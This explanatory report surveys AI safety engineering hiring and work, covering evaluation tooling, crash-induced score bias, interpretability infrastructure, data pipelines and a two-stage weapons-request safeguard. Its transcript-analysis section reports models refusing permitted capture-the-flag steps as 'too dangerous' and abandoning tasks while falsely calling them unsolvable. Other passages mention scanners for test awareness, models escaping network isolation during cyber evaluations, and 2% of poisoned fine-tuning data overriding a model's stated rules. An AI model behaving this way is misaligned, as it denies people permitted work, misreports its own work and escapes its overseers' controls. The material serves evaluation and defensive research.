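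The managers also talked about coding agents. Some teams at frontier labs said that the way they worked had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards agents that build entire features on their own. Senior engineers got much more out of them than juniors did. An agent can produce code that works but is badly organised, which makes each later change harder. An experienced engineer notices this and tells the agent what to fix, while a junior often accepts the code and builds on it until somebody has to rewrite the whole thing. In this account, juniors lack judgement about software design, which more ML theory wouldn't give them.

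The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, though this is managers' impression, not a measured effect of coding agents. Kidd is more hopeful for young people. He agrees that experienced people are in great demand, but he thinks the tools are so new that young people who use them every day can be better with them than older colleagues who don't. Both views could be right about different juniors. Either way, an applicant who can't explain why an agent's code is bad will have trouble showing the independence that managers want.

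### "Start applying" or "hit the ground running"

In 2021 Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, gave engineers a more encouraging message in *AI safety needs great engineers*. He wrote that the major safety labs wanted to interview anybody who could write a substantial pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase) for a major ML library. He said that every engineer at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before coming to AI safety, and that the only other firm requirement was being easy to get on with.

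BlueDot's *I'm an experienced SWE* gives software engineers similar advice: "Start applying." It suggests work that needs little ML, such as scaling an experiment from a thousand examples to millions, or finding out why evaluation runs fail overnight. An engineer doing this work doesn't have to know how to design a loss function and can get most of the necessary background by asking researchers good questions. Inventing new kinds of reinforcement learning for alignment, or leading a research direction, takes far more ML expertise.

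Hiring managers told BlueDot that they most needed people who could "hit the ground running". They wanted people who could own and lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. BlueDot used these conversations to write a profile of a suitable engineer. This engineer makes good decisions about the structure of complex systems, has shipped high-quality code at a large technology company or a fast-moving startup, can turn vague requests into working software in unfamiliar settings, and helps a junior colleague who is stuck on a bug. The profile mentions ML once, listing "ML pipelines" with databases and large codebases as examples of complex systems.

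The two messages are mostly about different things. "Start applying" means that experienced engineers needn't wait until they know more ML, while "hit the ground running" is about working independently and applies to everyone, including people who know a lot of ML. An engineer with eight years of experience in running large systems and no ML could reasonably act on both. A new graduate who has spent a year on ML courses may know enough ML for some of the jobs and still not get one, because nobody has time to supervise them, and another six months of theory would do little to change that.

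Nearly all the ML requirements in these studies concern people who design or run experiments. In 2024 the frontier labs wanted Iterators to have a strong ML background, and in 2025 the leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey excluded technical research from their remark about short courses. Teichman's interviewees still valued practical ML training of the kind bootcamps offer, but they gave equal weight to navigating a large codebase, coordinating with other teams, and knowing whether code has to last a week or several years. None of the studies reports a demand for ML theory in the strict sense.

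The encouraging message can still mislead people, because hiring standards were always high. Many working developers could not make a substantial change to a major ML library. In a reply to Jones, a self-taught web programmer described four frustrating years of trying to get into ML or AI safety. The programmer wrote that people in the field called the problem an emergency but seemed to want only the very best programmers who could live near San Francisco. Around the same time, Redwood Research, a nonprofit safety lab, received 500 applications for an ML bootcamp with 30 places.

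BlueDot's claim that many organisations want engineers even when they have no open posts is also hard to check. The person who wrote it works in neither engineering nor AI safety research and relied on feedback from seven people. Kidd is more specific about who benefits, saying that there are always jobs for the best people and that an exceptionally good coder can get one.

### Experienced people who still struggle to get in

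Many people in the middle of successful careers have trouble getting hired, even though employers seem to want mainly experience and independence. *AI safety is maturing* draws on seven interviews and one written answer, from about 20 organisations contacted, about hiring for operations, management and similar work. The organisations most often found new staff through personal connections. Open hiring rounds often brought in few applicants, or applicants who knew too little about the field.

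Later in 2026 the same interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and to seven people involved in hiring. Thirteen of the professionals, who had worked for 15 years on average in technology, policy, operations, law, consulting or communications, called it the most complicated career move they had made. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Another had about 15 years of senior experience with digital products and found that organisations couldn't think of a way to use it.

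Part of the trouble was the number of applicants. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Employers also struggled to judge careers from outside the field. Five people on the hiring side described questions, such as which events candidates had attended, that tested knowledge of the AI safety community more than ability to do the job. But employers had some reason to be cautious. At one organisation, candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, and somebody with a less obvious background did very well.

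These interviews are weaker evidence about engineers than about managers. Most of the jobs were not technical, and a programmer can show an employer code, which is easier to assess than fifteen years of running operations. Most of the professionals also came forward after reading the first article, so people who had found the move hard were probably more likely to take part. But Teichman's interviews, which were mainly about technical work, also showed how much employers rely on recommendations from people they know. An experienced engineer may fail to get an interview because nobody at the organisation has seen their work, and wrongly blame a lack of ML knowledge.

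One way around this is to contribute to the open-source tools that safety researchers use, which BlueDot recommends to engineers who are already applying. The maintainers of a tool such as Inspect review each proposed change, so they see how a stranger writes code, responds to criticism and works without much help.

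## What public evaluation code shows about the work

Anyone can read the code, documentation and dated list of changes for Inspect, the evaluation software that UK AISI develops with Meridian Labs. According to its online guide, *Inspect*, the software connects to models from more than 20 providers and comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations.

### One evaluation run

An evaluation in Inspect has three parts. The dataset holds the tasks and the correct answers, the solver gets an answer from the model, and the scorer grades it. In one of the guide's examples, a "capture the flag" test, a model explores a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. The engineer describes the whole test in about twenty lines of Python, because the framework handles most of what can go wrong while the test runs.

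Loading the tasks mostly means handling data formats, which takes patience with other people's data but no ML. HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, stores each correct answer as a number, so the engineer has to write a short function that turns 0 into A, 1 into B and so on. If that function is off by one, Inspect will mark right answers wrong. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records a similar bug in Inspect itself, where blank options shifted the answer letters until Inspect began to reject them in October 2026. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* also recommends tying each dataset to an exact version, since its owner might change the questions later.

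Prompting the model is harder, because AI companies limit how many requests a customer can send. Asking 500 questions one after another would be slow, and sending all 500 at once would probably exceed the limit. Inspect adjusts its rate to fall in between, using a method that engineers who have worked on network traffic will recognise. According to UK AISI's *Model Concurrency*, it starts with 20 simultaneous requests, raises the number quickly while the provider keeps up, and stops at 100 unless the engineer sets another ceiling. When the provider refuses a request for exceeding the limit, Inspect cuts the number by a fifth and waits at least 15 seconds before cutting again, so a burst of refusals leads to only one cut. A server fault pauses the growth but doesn't cause a cut, since sending fewer requests wouldn't repair the server.

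Engineers also have to decide how to handle failed requests. Inspect retries after 3 seconds and roughly doubles the wait each time, up to 30 minutes, with no limit on retries by default. A run can therefore show as "Running" while the provider refuses every request, as METR's *Eval Set Config Reference* warns. An engineer can set a maximum number of retries, but then has to decide what happens to tasks that never got an answer. Contributors can also stall a run by accident. Inspect works on many tasks at once by switching to another whenever one is waiting, so a single web request in the ordinary blocking style holds up all the other tasks, according to UK AISI's *Parallelism*.

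Providers also keep changing their programming interfaces. In October 2026, requests to Perplexity failed after the company moved its Sonar models to a different interface, and a new version of Anthropic's Python library broke Inspect's connection to Anthropic's models. Other faults are specific to one model. For example, one version of Gemini kept repeating tool calls after it had received the results. An engineer fixing these faults has to know how the messages, tool calls and results in a conversation fit together, but not how the developer trained the model.

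In an agent test, the model writes a command, Inspect runs it in the sandbox and returns the output, and the model chooses its next step. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on messages, tokens, time or cost. The sandbox is often a Docker container, which shares the core of the host computer's operating system. Containers use memory and processor time, so Inspect runs at most two per available processor by default.

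Isolation matters more here than in most software, because a test may involve getting the model to break into systems. Until October, Inspect used the host computer to unpack archives from the container, so an agent could have filled the host's disk. Inspect also used high privileges to read files from containers, so a link planted in the sandbox could have led it to a protected file. UK AISI fixed both problems and changed the default settings so that containers can't write to the host's folders.

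Network isolation can fail as well. OpenAI has reported that its models reached the public internet during cyber evaluations by outside testers. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, but Irregular, another tester, had meant to keep its tests offline. Knowledge of Linux, containers and networks prepares an engineer well for this part of the work in a way that ML knowledge alone does not.

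Scoring can be as simple as checking that the flag appears in the answer. For free-form answers, Inspect can use another model as the grader, but the grader can fail too. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, an answer that is wrong or in the wrong format counts against the model. If the scoring code crashes or the grader's verdict is unreadable, Inspect leaves the task out of the average. A run with one right answer, one wrong answer, one scoring crash and one unreadable verdict therefore has an accuracy of 1/2, provided the engineer has allowed it to continue after errors. If the third task had instead crashed while the model was still working, and the engineer had told Inspect to grade unfinished work, the accuracy could be 1/3. To choose between these settings, the engineer needs a clear idea of what the percentage is meant to measure.

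At the end, Inspect stores the scores and transcripts in a log. It writes finished tasks to the log in batches. Running more tasks at once speeds up the run but makes these writes less frequent, so a crash can destroy more results. As a safeguard, Inspect keeps unsaved results in a separate database for three days after the process stops, according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*.

If a few tasks hang and somebody kills the run, a restart picks up the same tasks and may hang again, so Inspect lets the engineer close them as errors. The engineer can also set a limit on unfinished tasks above which Inspect won't close them, because the cause may be an outage at the provider. People who have built payment systems or hospital databases will have met most of these problems before.

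### How crashed runs distort a safety result

Suppose an engineer runs 500 tasks and the model passes 300 of them, or 60%. If the tasks are like a random sample of those the test is meant to cover, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in that percentage, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. Suppose also that 25 of the runs crash because their sandboxes run out of memory, and the software counts them as failures. The model would have passed about 15 of those tasks, so its score falls to 285 out of 500, or 57%. The crashes have lowered the score by 3 points, which is more than the standard error.

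A 3-point drop is within the 95% confidence interval, which extends 4.3 points either side, so nobody would notice it from the score alone. Running 5,000 tasks would reduce the standard error to 0.7 points, but if 5% of the runs still crash, the score will still be 3 points too low.

The damage can be worse when somebody compares two models. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) recommends a paired comparison, which relies on both models having done the same tasks. The engineer subtracts one model's score from the other's on each task and averages the differences. The standard error of that average is SD/√N, where SD is the standard deviation of the differences and N is the number of tasks. This is usually more precise than comparing two separate averages, because it removes the variation caused by some tasks being harder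 than others.

Two equally good models might each pass 60% of the 500 tasks and get different results on only 8% of them, half in each direction. If the 25 crashes affect only one model, it seems to be 3 points worse, with a standard error of about 1.45 points. The 95% interval, roughly 0.2 to 5.8 points, excludes zero, so the difference looks statistically significant. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of about 3.1 points and no significant difference. Comparing the models task by task is the better method, but here it makes the false finding look more convincing because it removes random noise without removing the error caused by the crashes. If the test measures a dangerous skill, the organisation may conclude that a new model is safer than the old one when it isn't.

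Leaving out the crashed runs gives 285 passes in 475 runs, or 60% again, but that score is only right if crashes are unrelated to difficulty. Long, hard tasks may use the most memory and so crash more often. If the model would have failed all 25 of the tasks that crashed, leaving them out raises its score from 60% to 63%. Retrying crashed tasks can also bias the score. UK AISI warns that if a bug appears only with certain inputs, the model gets extra attempts at those tasks, and it advises engineers to check whether the retried tasks have noticeably different results. By default, Inspect stops the whole run at the first error, which is annoying but avoids the problem.

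Inspect records these crashes as errors. But if a program is missing from the sandbox, the model gets the reply "command not found" and may give up. The log then contains an ordinary wrong answer, and someone has to read the transcript to find the cause.

### Reading thousands of transcripts

UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that the institute's evaluations produce thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long. Nobody can read them all, so the institute worked with Meridian Labs to build Inspect Scout, a program that runs "scanners" over transcripts to look for particular events. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists refusals, missing commands and signs that a model has detected that it is being tested among these events. A scanner can be a plain text search or a set of questions for a language model.

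*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at UK AISI, METR and five other organisations, shows how an engineer might build a log-analysis tool. The researchers gave models capture-the-flag challenges, and the scores were unexpectedly low. When they read some of the transcripts, they found models declining key steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. They first searched for refusals using the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but this missed many because models phrase refusals in different ways.

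They then wrote instructions for a language model to sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. In early runs the scanner sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading it, so they stated more clearly where the transcript ended and the grading began. When they compared its labels with a person's on 400 transcripts, the scanner had put 99.0% in the right category. It scored 0.998 on whether there was any refusal, where 1 means no missed refusals and no false alarms. During this check they also found models that abandoned a task while claiming it was unsolvable, so they added this to their definition of an indirect refusal.

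The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. The researcher personally labelled the transcripts, and Dubois and colleagues recommend several independent raters for more subjective judgements, such as whether an answer is harmful. Their description of the check names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model achieved the result. They also admit that nobody knows how many transcripts such a check should include.

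The scanner is only about fifty lines of Python. Most of the effort went into reading transcripts, defining a refusal and checking the labels, which is closer to research than to software development. This work requires a feel for how models behave and some basic statistics. The same skills are useful to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its parent agency, NIST, says the center's staff have worked on transcript review tools and helped shape some of Scout's features.

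### Turning papers into ready-made evaluations

Researchers often publish an evaluation with code that nobody maintains afterwards. Inspect Evals is a library of such evaluations rewritten for Inspect. Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, the maintainers' page on a funding site, names UK AISI, the American centre and METR among the library's users. The library changes quickly. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) came out on 25 September, and its *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) on 23 November.

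In 2025 Abbas and colleagues, who then maintained the library, described eight months of running it. Volunteers did much of the work in five-week groups, each with a technical project manager supervising five to ten engineers. Each volunteer wrote a plan and had the manager and another volunteer review it before starting to code. The finished version needed automated tests, and somebody had to read the logs to make sure that a person or a leading model could complete the tasks.

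The maintainers also wanted results within 5% of those in the original paper. Bigger gaps were fairly common, often because the exact model settings hadn't been published. To limit costs, contributors often tested only a random part of the dataset, spending at most $100 or using 10% to 20% of the questions. With 100 questions and a 60% pass rate, the standard error is nearly 5 percentage points, so even a perfect copy of the original test could easily miss the target by chance.

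A model may also answer the same question differently each time, so contributors need to know how many times to ask it. Abbas and colleagues run 100 random questions ten times each, then calculate E[σ²], the average variance between attempts at the same question, and Var(x̄), the variance between the questions' average scores. If every question gets K attempts, the noise from repetition falls to E[σ²]/K. Once this noise is much smaller than Var(x̄), more attempts cost money and add hardly any precision. For example, if the two variances are 0.10 and 0.15, five attempts reduce the first to 0.02, so the engineer would do better to add questions.

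When a test uses a model as the grader, UK AISI also advises contributors to start with 50 to 100 answers rated by people or by a stronger grader, because a standard error measures only sampling noise, not whether the grader's standards match the experts'. The institute also prefers code that crashes on an error to code that hides it and continues. Contributors to the library have to read a paper closely enough to reproduce its test, which is part of working ML knowledge, but many can do so without training a model. The statistics don't go beyond an introductory university course.

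### Eighteen days of changes to Inspect

UK AISI published eight releases of Inspect between 14 and 31 October 2026. The changelog for these releases has 122 entries: 87 bug fixes, 29 new features, five speed improvements and one reversal. The table sorts the entries roughly, based on their one-line descriptions.

| Kind of work | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General software | 93 | Log storage, file permissions, the transcript viewer, Windows file paths |
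| Model interfaces and conversation handling | 22 | Support for Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3.1 Pro, token counts, repeated tool calls |
| Rules of measurement | 7 | What happens when an agent reaches a limit, how to count working time |
| Training or modifying a model | 0 | |
| ML theory | 0 | |

The 22 entries about models are the closest to ML, and they mostly concern a model's inputs and outputs. The measurement entries are closer to research. For example, if a model has an hour to work and spends ten minutes waiting for an overloaded server, somebody has to decide whether those minutes count towards the hour.

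Some entries could fit in more than one row. Ten concern "sentinel", a feature that lets monitors watch agents during a run. Nearly all of these deal with message lists, settings and version numbers rather than the research question of what a monitor should look for. Much of the rest is maintenance that any large project needs, such as repairing an automated test that could not fail.

Inspect is a tool for researchers, so most of the list was likely to be software work. The code behind a paper on training methods would look very different. The number of entries is a poor measure of effort, since a new model name and a week of work on file permissions each get one line. The list doesn't show who wrote each change, or how much a coding agent did.

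The list also leaves out most failed work, because proposals that the maintainers turned down never reach it. It does include one reversal. On 6 October the maintainers moved Inspect's core data types to a new package, and eight days later they moved them back, with no explanation in the list. The entire entry for the 12 October release is "Internal improvements."

### From one laptop to a shared platform

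METR used to run its evaluations on Vivaria, a web application it built. The project's site, METR's *Vivaria*, recommends Inspect for new work and says that METR is moving its internal tools there too. METR's *Inspect Hawk* describes Hawk, a platform METR has since built on top of Inspect. A user lists the tasks, agents and models in one file, and Hawk runs every combination on Amazon's cloud computers. Each evaluation runs in its own isolated environment, the sandboxes run in separate ones, and the results go into a searchable database. Hawk also manages the passwords for model providers and controls who may run each model or read its transcripts.

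The hardest parts of this are cloud infrastructure and access control, and an engineer could build much of it without knowing how a neural network learns. METR uses slightly modified copies of Inspect and Scout on its own systems, so someone also has to keep those copies up to date with the original project, which sometimes publishes two releases in a day.

*Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes similar doubts about switching. Apollo Research worried about the effort of moving its tests and about losing control over major design decisions, but a trial convinced it that Inspect's developers were competent and would take its needs seriously. Engineers benefit from the shared tool because what they learn by contributing to it is useful to several employers.

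Engineers can contribute to Inspect without changing Inspect itself, because it accepts extensions for new kinds of sandbox, storage and model provider. People outside UK AISI have written some of its plugins. *Extending Inspect framework integrating Weights and Biases* describes one from a mentorship programme in Cambridge. Results usually stayed in files on one person's computer, which made them hard to compare or audit, so the plugin sends them to an online service where a whole team can see them. A newcomer could plausibly build something of this size.

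### Work that never reaches a public repository

UK AISI runs its research on a private platform, and outsiders know about some of the engineering behind it only because the institute has written about it. Its *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, from July 2026, describes how its engineering, security and cyber teams spent two weeks using AI models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of the platform. The copy had the same defences as the real one but no real data. The teams assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's work or steal passwords.

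The teams had a coding agent review the source code, let an agent built with Inspect attack the running system by itself, and had a security researcher work with a model and approve each action. The attacks on the running system, with and without the researcher, uncovered a flaw that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. Exploiting it required chaining five steps, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for less than £150, and model use for the whole project cost under £1,000.

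These figures don't include the engineers' time, which turned out to be the scarcer resource. The source code review was the easiest to set up and produced the most "high" and "critical" warnings, but it took the most human time. Many problems were less serious than the model's ratings indicated, and some weren't exploitable at all. Only an experienced engineer who knew the system could tell which mattered.

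A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to use other credentials. Fixing these problems takes knowledge of cloud permissions and security, and an understanding of what a capable agent is likely to try.

Even if UK AISI made the platform's code public, the repository would show only part of this work. It would contain the repairs, but not the meetings in which three teams agreed on what to attack, or the attempts that failed. It also wouldn't show the time an expert spent recognising that some of the warnings concerned trade-offs the engineers had made deliberately, because that work didn't change the code.

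## What published engineering reports show about interpretability, training data and live safeguards

Blog posts and papers describe some of the work that never reaches a public repository. Anthropic, the interpretability company Goodfire and several research groups have explained how they look inside models, make training data and block dangerous requests. Organisations mostly publish what worked, and Anthropic's and Goodfire's accounts of interpretability engineering both end by inviting engineers to apply, so they probably leave out the duller problems and the unsolved ones.

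### Getting activations out of a model

Activations are hard to read directly, because a model spreads one concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. To separate the concepts, researchers often train a second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. In a common version, it takes the activations for one token, x, and turns them into a much longer list of "features", f = max(0, Wx + b). It then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features, as x̂ = Vf + c. W, V, b and c are the weights that training adjusts to lower this loss:

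‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part of the loss is high when the rebuilt activations are inaccurate, and the second is high when many features are active at once. The researcher sets λ to balance the two. Because the second part limits how many features are active per token, each feature tends to represent something recognisable, such as legal boilerplate or a Python error message.

First-year university mathematics is enough to follow this work. *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, an EA Forum summary of a discussion among the company's researchers, describes the mathematics as relatively simple and the distributed computing as the real challenge. The computing is hard because there is so much data. If a model computes 4,096 numbers per token in one layer, and each takes two bytes, a billion tokens produce about 8.2 terabytes. Saving the numbers from 40 such layers would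 take about 328 terabytes.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from February 2026, describes a project to collect activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion weights, for 3 billion tokens of text. Even compressed, the activations filled about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. Collecting them at 100 tokens per second, which Goodfire gives as a naive speed, would have taken nearly a year, so its engineers modified SGLang, an open-source program that serves large models to many users at high speed.

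SGLang is fast because it rearranges the work, which makes it hard to tell which activations belong to which token. It joins text from unrelated requests into one long row, cuts long documents into chunks, and splits the model across eight GPUs that each compute part of the result. The engineers copied the activations at a point where the GPUs had already combined these parts, so they didn't have to reassemble them. They also had all the text in advance, so the model only had to process it. This is much faster than generating text because the model can process many tokens at once. The engineers could therefore leave out support for an optimisation that mainly speeds up generation.

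The next problem was copying the data out, because waiting for each transfer would slow the model badly. The modified server quickly copies the activations to a spare area of GPU memory and continues running the model. A separate process moves them to the computer's main memory, and another sorts them back into documents and labels them with their source and position. It then compresses them and writes them to disk. Each machine handled 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines could finish in six hours.

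Mistakes in the labels are dangerous because they don't crash anything. If every label is off by one token, the autoencoder still trains normally, but researchers look at the wrong words when they try to work out what a feature means.

### Why shuffling is hard

The activations also have to be shuffled before the autoencoder trains on them, because a batch taken in the original order might come entirely from one legal contract. The autoencoder would adjust to contracts, then to whatever came next. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how this simple step became a difficult engineering problem.

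At first the data fitted on one GPU, where shuffling is trivial. By the time the team was working on a 2023 paper about a very small model, it had 100 billion data points of about a kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes. Its first method for shuffling large datasets divided the output among many jobs, each of which read the entire dataset and kept only the records that belonged in its part. If a job can hold 100 gigabytes in memory, 100 terabytes takes 1,000 jobs, which together read 100 petabytes. The shuffle first took hours and later days.

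The team extended a better method they found in a blog post. Each job now reads only its own part of the data, shuffles it and distributes it across 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together contain the first hundredth of the final order, the second files contain the second hundredth, and so on. This replaces one enormous shuffle with 100 shuffles, each a hundredth of the size. If these are still too big for memory, the engineers run another pass.

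With 100 gigabytes of memory per job, one pass can shuffle 100 gigabytes, two passes 10 terabytes and three passes a petabyte. The 8.2 terabytes in the earlier example would need two passes. Anthropic's 100 terabytes would need three, so the jobs would read 300 terabytes in total instead of 100 petabytes.

Anthropic chose the slow method because it was quick to write. Many research ideas fail, so the team doesn't invest much in infrastructure until an idea has shown some success. An engineer used to building everything to last might find this uncomfortable, but hiring managers asked for this same ability to judge how long code has to last.

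Once the autoencoder has learned its features, researchers need to see examples of each one. Anthropic searches 100 million tokens for those that activate each of several million features most strongly, and also takes a random sample of weaker matches. Each job in this search covers a slice of the text and a slice of the features, and a later step combines the results. Researchers also want to see the words around each example, but the examples for any one feature are scattered across the dataset, so the engineers added a pass that reads the activations in the order they are stored and writes the useful ones to a separate file for each group of features.

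The autoencoder can also be too large for a GPU's memory. With 4,096 activations per token and about a million features, W and V contain 8.6 billion weights. At four bytes each, the weights take up 34 gigabytes. Common training methods store two more numbers per weight, which brings the total to about 103 gigabytes, not counting data. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, the researcher who posts as chanind-goodfire fitted a million features onto a single GPU by using less precise numbers for much of the arithmetic. The work covered one layer of each of two small models.

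Most of this work needs the third level of knowledge, large-scale training and serving systems, plus enough understanding of transformers to know where to copy the activations. Training the autoencoder and judging its features takes working ML knowledge. Neither company describes using ML theory. In 2024 Anthropic's team of 18 included people from neuroscience, biology, physics and data visualisation as well as software engineering, and the company wanted generalists who could build pipelines, run experiments and make better use of GPUs.

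### Making the data for a safety experiment

Researchers testing whether a training method makes models safer often have to create their own training examples. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) describe this process in unusual detail in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They studied midtraining, an extra stage in which a model reads documents about how AI systems behave before it learns to act as an assistant. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. In one set of documents the clerks follow a charter of fairness rules, and in another they minimise cost.

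Language models wrote all the documents. One model planned them, choosing details such as the title and intended readers of an incident report. Several others wrote drafts, and each then criticised and rewrote its own. A judge model checked each rewritten draft against five criteria, such as whether its statement of the rule and its reasoning were correct, and rejected any that failed one. At first the judge was also one of the writers, so it marked some of its own work. The researchers stopped using it as a writer for later batches.

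Ordinary programs made further checks. They rejected documents under 800 characters, documents that copied twelve words in a row from the rules, and near-duplicates. To find near-duplicates, a program lists every run of five characters in each document and compares the lists. If A and B are the two sets of runs, their similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of runs they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two documents with 1,000 different runs each, 840 of them shared, have a similarity of 840/1,160, or 0.724. That is just above the limit of 0.72, so one of them has to go. Of 117,501 documents in the main collection, 94,733 (80.6%) survived all the checks.

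The researchers also had to keep test material out of the training data, so that a model couldn't score well by remembering it. They reserved 26 crew names and eight port names for the test and threw out any training document that used one. They had 100 templates for presenting the voyages, such as memos, tables and telegrams, and kept ten for testing. They made each smaller dataset the beginning of the next larger one, so if a model trained on more data behaved differently, a completely different selection of data could not be the cause.

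After midtraining, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter favoured the cheapest crew. A script calculated the right answers, so nobody had to label them by hand. In tests where the charter favoured a different crew, a model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still talked about the charter much as before.

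This is a good argument for checking data carefully, though it exaggerates the danger of ordinary mistakes. Random errors would partly cancel out, whereas the 164 examples all pushed in the same direction. But a bug in the script that calculates the answers could easily produce errors that do the same.

Baines and colleagues also report problems with their experiments. In an early version of one, the charter didn't always settle which crew to choose. When it didn't, models picked the cheapest of the remaining crews, so the experiment could not fully separate the two motives. In another experiment, models that had learned an invented programming language solved problems in ways that avoided rules missing from the fine-tuning examples, which made it look as if they had applied those rules. The researchers recommend writing small tests of easy cases beforehand, a habit that most software engineers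 already have.

### Filtering text that already exists

Other projects start with text from the web and remove unwanted material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on text without certain biology documents, to test whether this would keep the models from learning information related to biological weapons. Their pipeline first checks each document for words on a blocklist, a step that needs only ordinary processors. More than 91% of the documents in the main training stage contained fewer than two of these words and passed without further checks. A small language model then classified the rest. Building and running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

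The classifier gives each document a probability of containing unwanted knowledge, and the filter removes documents that score above a chosen cut-off. With a cut-off of about 1%, it removed 4.96% of the documents from the final stage of training, and with a cut-off of 50% it removed 2.02%. Choosing the cut-off takes more than programming skill, because a lower one removes more of the unwanted material but also more harmless biology.

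Test material could have leaked into the classifier's own training data in a less obvious way. Nearly all of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the researchers had a language model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles. If a paper had been in the training set and its lecture version in the test set, the classifier would have been tested on nearly the same content it was trained on. To prevent this, the researchers kept all versions of a paper in the same set. They also published 18 models, naming each after the filtering and other safeguards it had received, so that others can tell which version they are using.

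Duplicates can be equally hard to spot. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) used 18,447 conversations containing risky advice. One experiment needed only the questions, and about 15,400 were left after repeats were removed. A program that looked for identical conversations would have missed these repeats, because the same question could appear with different answers.

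### Who cleans the data

The people who run the experiments mostly do the work that the forum post asks about, with language models and scripts doing much of the reading. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien led the filtering and the training of the models, solved problems with the tests and wrote much of the paper. Stephen Casper led the attacks on the models and the experiments with other safeguards. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), another study of training data, credits three project leaders with running the vast majority of the experiments and other people with helping on early versions of the evaluations.

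AI now does a good deal of this work. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on safety training in many languages, language models generated, translated and judged all the data. The researchers inspected and tested the code that AI tools had written, checked every reported number against the original results, and reviewed some of the cultural material by hand. Baines and colleagues also used AI, under their supervision, to help run experiments. Engineers who clean data now spend less time reading individual examples and more time deciding what counts as a bad one, then checking whether the judge model's ratings fit that definition.

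These are small research teams. A company training a commercial model may divide the work differently, but the steps are similar. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model's developers removed duplicates and used automated filters to take out personal data and sexual content.

Infrastructure engineers are easy to overlook in such papers because they often appear only in the acknowledgements. O'Brien, Young and colleagues thank the staff of Isambard, a British supercomputer, for troubleshooting, and *Deep Ignorance* thanks a cloud company for help when hardware failed, but neither paper lists these people as authors.

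None of these projects depended on ML theory, but this kind of work needs practical ML knowledge. Someone has to fine-tune the models, notice when they have learned the wrong thing and understand the experiment well enough to spot a leak. Writing instructions for a judge model takes only a user's sense of how models behave, and removing duplicates is ordinary programming. Training a model with 100 billion weights also requires knowledge of large-scale systems.

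### Where a safeguard sits

Research data can wait overnight, but a safeguard on a public model has to decide while the user is waiting. In January 2026 Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described the system that Anthropic had built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works in two stages:

1. The user's message reaches the model, which begins to write an answer. A probe, a very small classifier, reads the activations that the model is already computing and updates a risk score as the text appears.
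2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the conversation to a separate language model that Anthropic has fine-tuned as a classifier. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

For each token, the probe multiplies the activations, a, by learned weights, w, and adds a constant, b, to get z = w·a + b. It then converts z into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For one open model with 46 layers, this would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate language model. The probe therefore adds very little computation, but engineers have to build it into the software that serves the model. They also have to train a new probe for each new model, since the weights fit only the activations of the model they were trained on.

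Training the probe is harder than using it. Each label in the training data covers an entire conversation, but the probe has to give a score after every token. If two conversations began with the same harmless paragraph and only one became dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% risk for that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the score, z, over 16 tokens and weighting the loss at each position in proportion to eᶻ. A position with a score of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4, so the harmless opening hardly affects training. In their tests with and without these changes, the probe worked best with both. An engineer with working ML knowledge could follow the reasoning and run the same comparison without proving a theorem.

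### What the safeguard costs

A year earlier, Anthropic's first version had added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. It also refused an extra 0.38% of conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). For the 2026 paper, Anthropic compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
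|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks on questions and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
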